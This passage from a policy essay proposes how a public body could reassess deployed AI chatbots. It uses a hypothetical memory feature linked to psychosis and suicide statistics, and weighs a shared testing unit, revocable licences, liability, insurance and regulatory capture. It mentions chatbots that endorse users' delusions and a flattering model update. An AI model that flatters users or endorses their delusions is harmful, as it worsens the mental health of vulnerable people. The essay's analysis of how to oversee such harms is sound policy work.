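The assessment takes only 30 days because the provider had earlier given the memory feature to a random half of its users for six months. Assessors match hospital records to 200,000 people in each half who were already heavy users before the experiment. They leave out people who became heavy users later because the memory itself could have made people use the chatbot more, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable. They find 60 admissions for psychosis among those with the memory and 30 among those without, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

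Without that experiment, the assessors might need a year. They would also lose months if they had to negotiate access to hospital records after the signal, so the body should make those agreements in advance. Pichler and colleagues similarly suggest preparing economic models before new evidence arrives. If the assessment overruns, the official could keep renewing the restriction until it became permanent without a hearing. The official should therefore be allowed only one renewal, unless the provider caused the delay.

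The committee has little reason to withdraw the whole chatbot, since the fault mostly disappears when the memory is off, and 99 million people use it less heavily. The provider submits a repaired version on day 40, but it still endorses delusions in 22% of the test conversations, so the memory stays off. By day 245, 150,000 of the heaviest users have left, many of them for a smaller app that nobody has tested, and the body puts that app at the top of its list.

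### Other ways to do it

As an alternative to a new body, the existing regulators of medicine, banking, schools and other sectors could share a unit that tests AI for them. These regulators already have legal powers and know their fields, and the unit would need to investigate a fault in a widely used model only once. But a regulator could ignore the unit's findings, so it should have to publish its response within a fixed time, say 30 days, and give reasons if it does nothing. A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious sector, so a legislature would have to assign it to a regulator, such as the consumer protection authority.

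**A licence that can be revoked** would reverse the default. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate for each high-risk use of an AI system in a particular place. To get one, the system must reach a threshold on each of five scores from 0 to 100, which cover risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The certificate expires, and the authority can revoke it after a serious incident or if the system changes beyond its approved scope. Hospitals and courts could then tell whether a system may operate, which audits and risk reports often don't make clear.

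The scoring is less convincing. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems whose scores are high enough, so a higher score presumably has to mean lower risk. More seriously, none of the scores measures benefit, so a tool that saves hundreds of lives would have to meet the same threshold as one that saves none. Saparning would also give each piece of evidence a digital fingerprint to reveal any later changes, but a fingerprint can't show that the evidence was true when it was submitted. A licence would suit a system with a narrow, dangerous use, such as controlling a power grid, much better than a general-purpose chatbot.

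**Liability and insurance** would rely more on courts and markets. The best argument for this is that a company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to look for that harm, even if no regulator has thought of it. Saparning considers insurance the most powerful way to enforce the certificates, because a hospital or port can't easily operate without cover. A rich chatbot company, though, might go without insurance and pay claims itself.

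Liability also fails when a product slightly raises a risk for many people. In the suicide illustration, 9,900 of the chatbot's users die by suicide in a year, and 900 of those deaths are due to the chatbot. If a family has only these statistics, the chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death is about 9%, far below the usual legal standard of more likely than not. Every family could lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 900 deaths. But if all the extra deaths are among the million heaviest users, that group has 990 deaths, and the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them is about 91%. A good assessment that identified this group could therefore make lawsuits much more effective.

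A claimant also has to sue a company or a person, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which has been preparing a legal statement on liability for AI harms, has confirmed this, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*.

**Any workable system will rely on companies for the first response, but their own reviews are not enough.** Companies have the logs and the engineers, and they can act faster than any authority, as OpenAI did when it started to replace its flattering update within three days. But a company that reviews its own product has revenue at stake and can choose which findings to publish. Outside audits don't solve this if the company picks the auditor and decides what the audit covers.

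The shared unit seems the best place to start because it needs the least new law, and courts and insurers could also use its evidence. For products that don't belong to any sector, it would need an authority with the power to act on a finding that a product does more harm than good.

### Capture, cost, expertise and innovation

Any such body could fall under the influence of the companies it reviews, because they know more about their products than it does and can offer its staff better jobs. The risk grows if everyone needs the body's certificate. Saparning lists "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the advantages of controlling such a certificate, which is close to a critic's description of capture. Public committee meetings and a waiting period before staff can join a provider would help. The body should also publish its reasons when it declines to review a product, since a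 captured regulator does most of its damage by failing to act. Politicians could also misuse the body to target a company they dislike, but this is harder if the triggers for review apply to every product in a class.

The cost of running the body looks manageable. If a review cost £1.5 million and the body did 20 a year, it would need £30 million a year, or 20p per account if shared among providers with 150 million accounts between them. The cost to companies and hospitals could be larger. Hill and colleagues cite complaints from AXREM, a trade association for medical imaging companies, about duplicated checks and overlapping cybersecurity requirements. Authorities could avoid some of this duplication by accepting one another's tests.

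Hiring experts is a harder problem, because AI companies can pay far more than a public body. If many regulators shared one unit, they would need fewer specialists, and universities could supply some of them under contract, as they do for NICE. AI can also do much of the routine testing, such as simulating thousands of distressed users, although a provider's model shouldn't grade its own answers. Psychiatrists would still have to check a sample of the results.

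The fear that reassessment would discourage innovation is reasonable. Investors may avoid a product that an official can restrict within five days, and the people it would have helped would be hard to identify. In *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), ai@cam, an AI initiative at the University of Cambridge, replies that much of the innovation people hope for can't happen without trustworthy institutions. That is plausible for hospitals, which hesitate to buy tools they can't trust, but chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without such institutions.

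For consumer products, a better reply is that the rules would be predictable. If the body published its trigger and put a time limit on interim orders, companies would be less likely to overreact as ByteDance and Alibaba did with their AI companions when the rules were vague. The body could also exempt products with few users unless the suspected harm was severe, so that a new start-up wouldn't need a compliance department.
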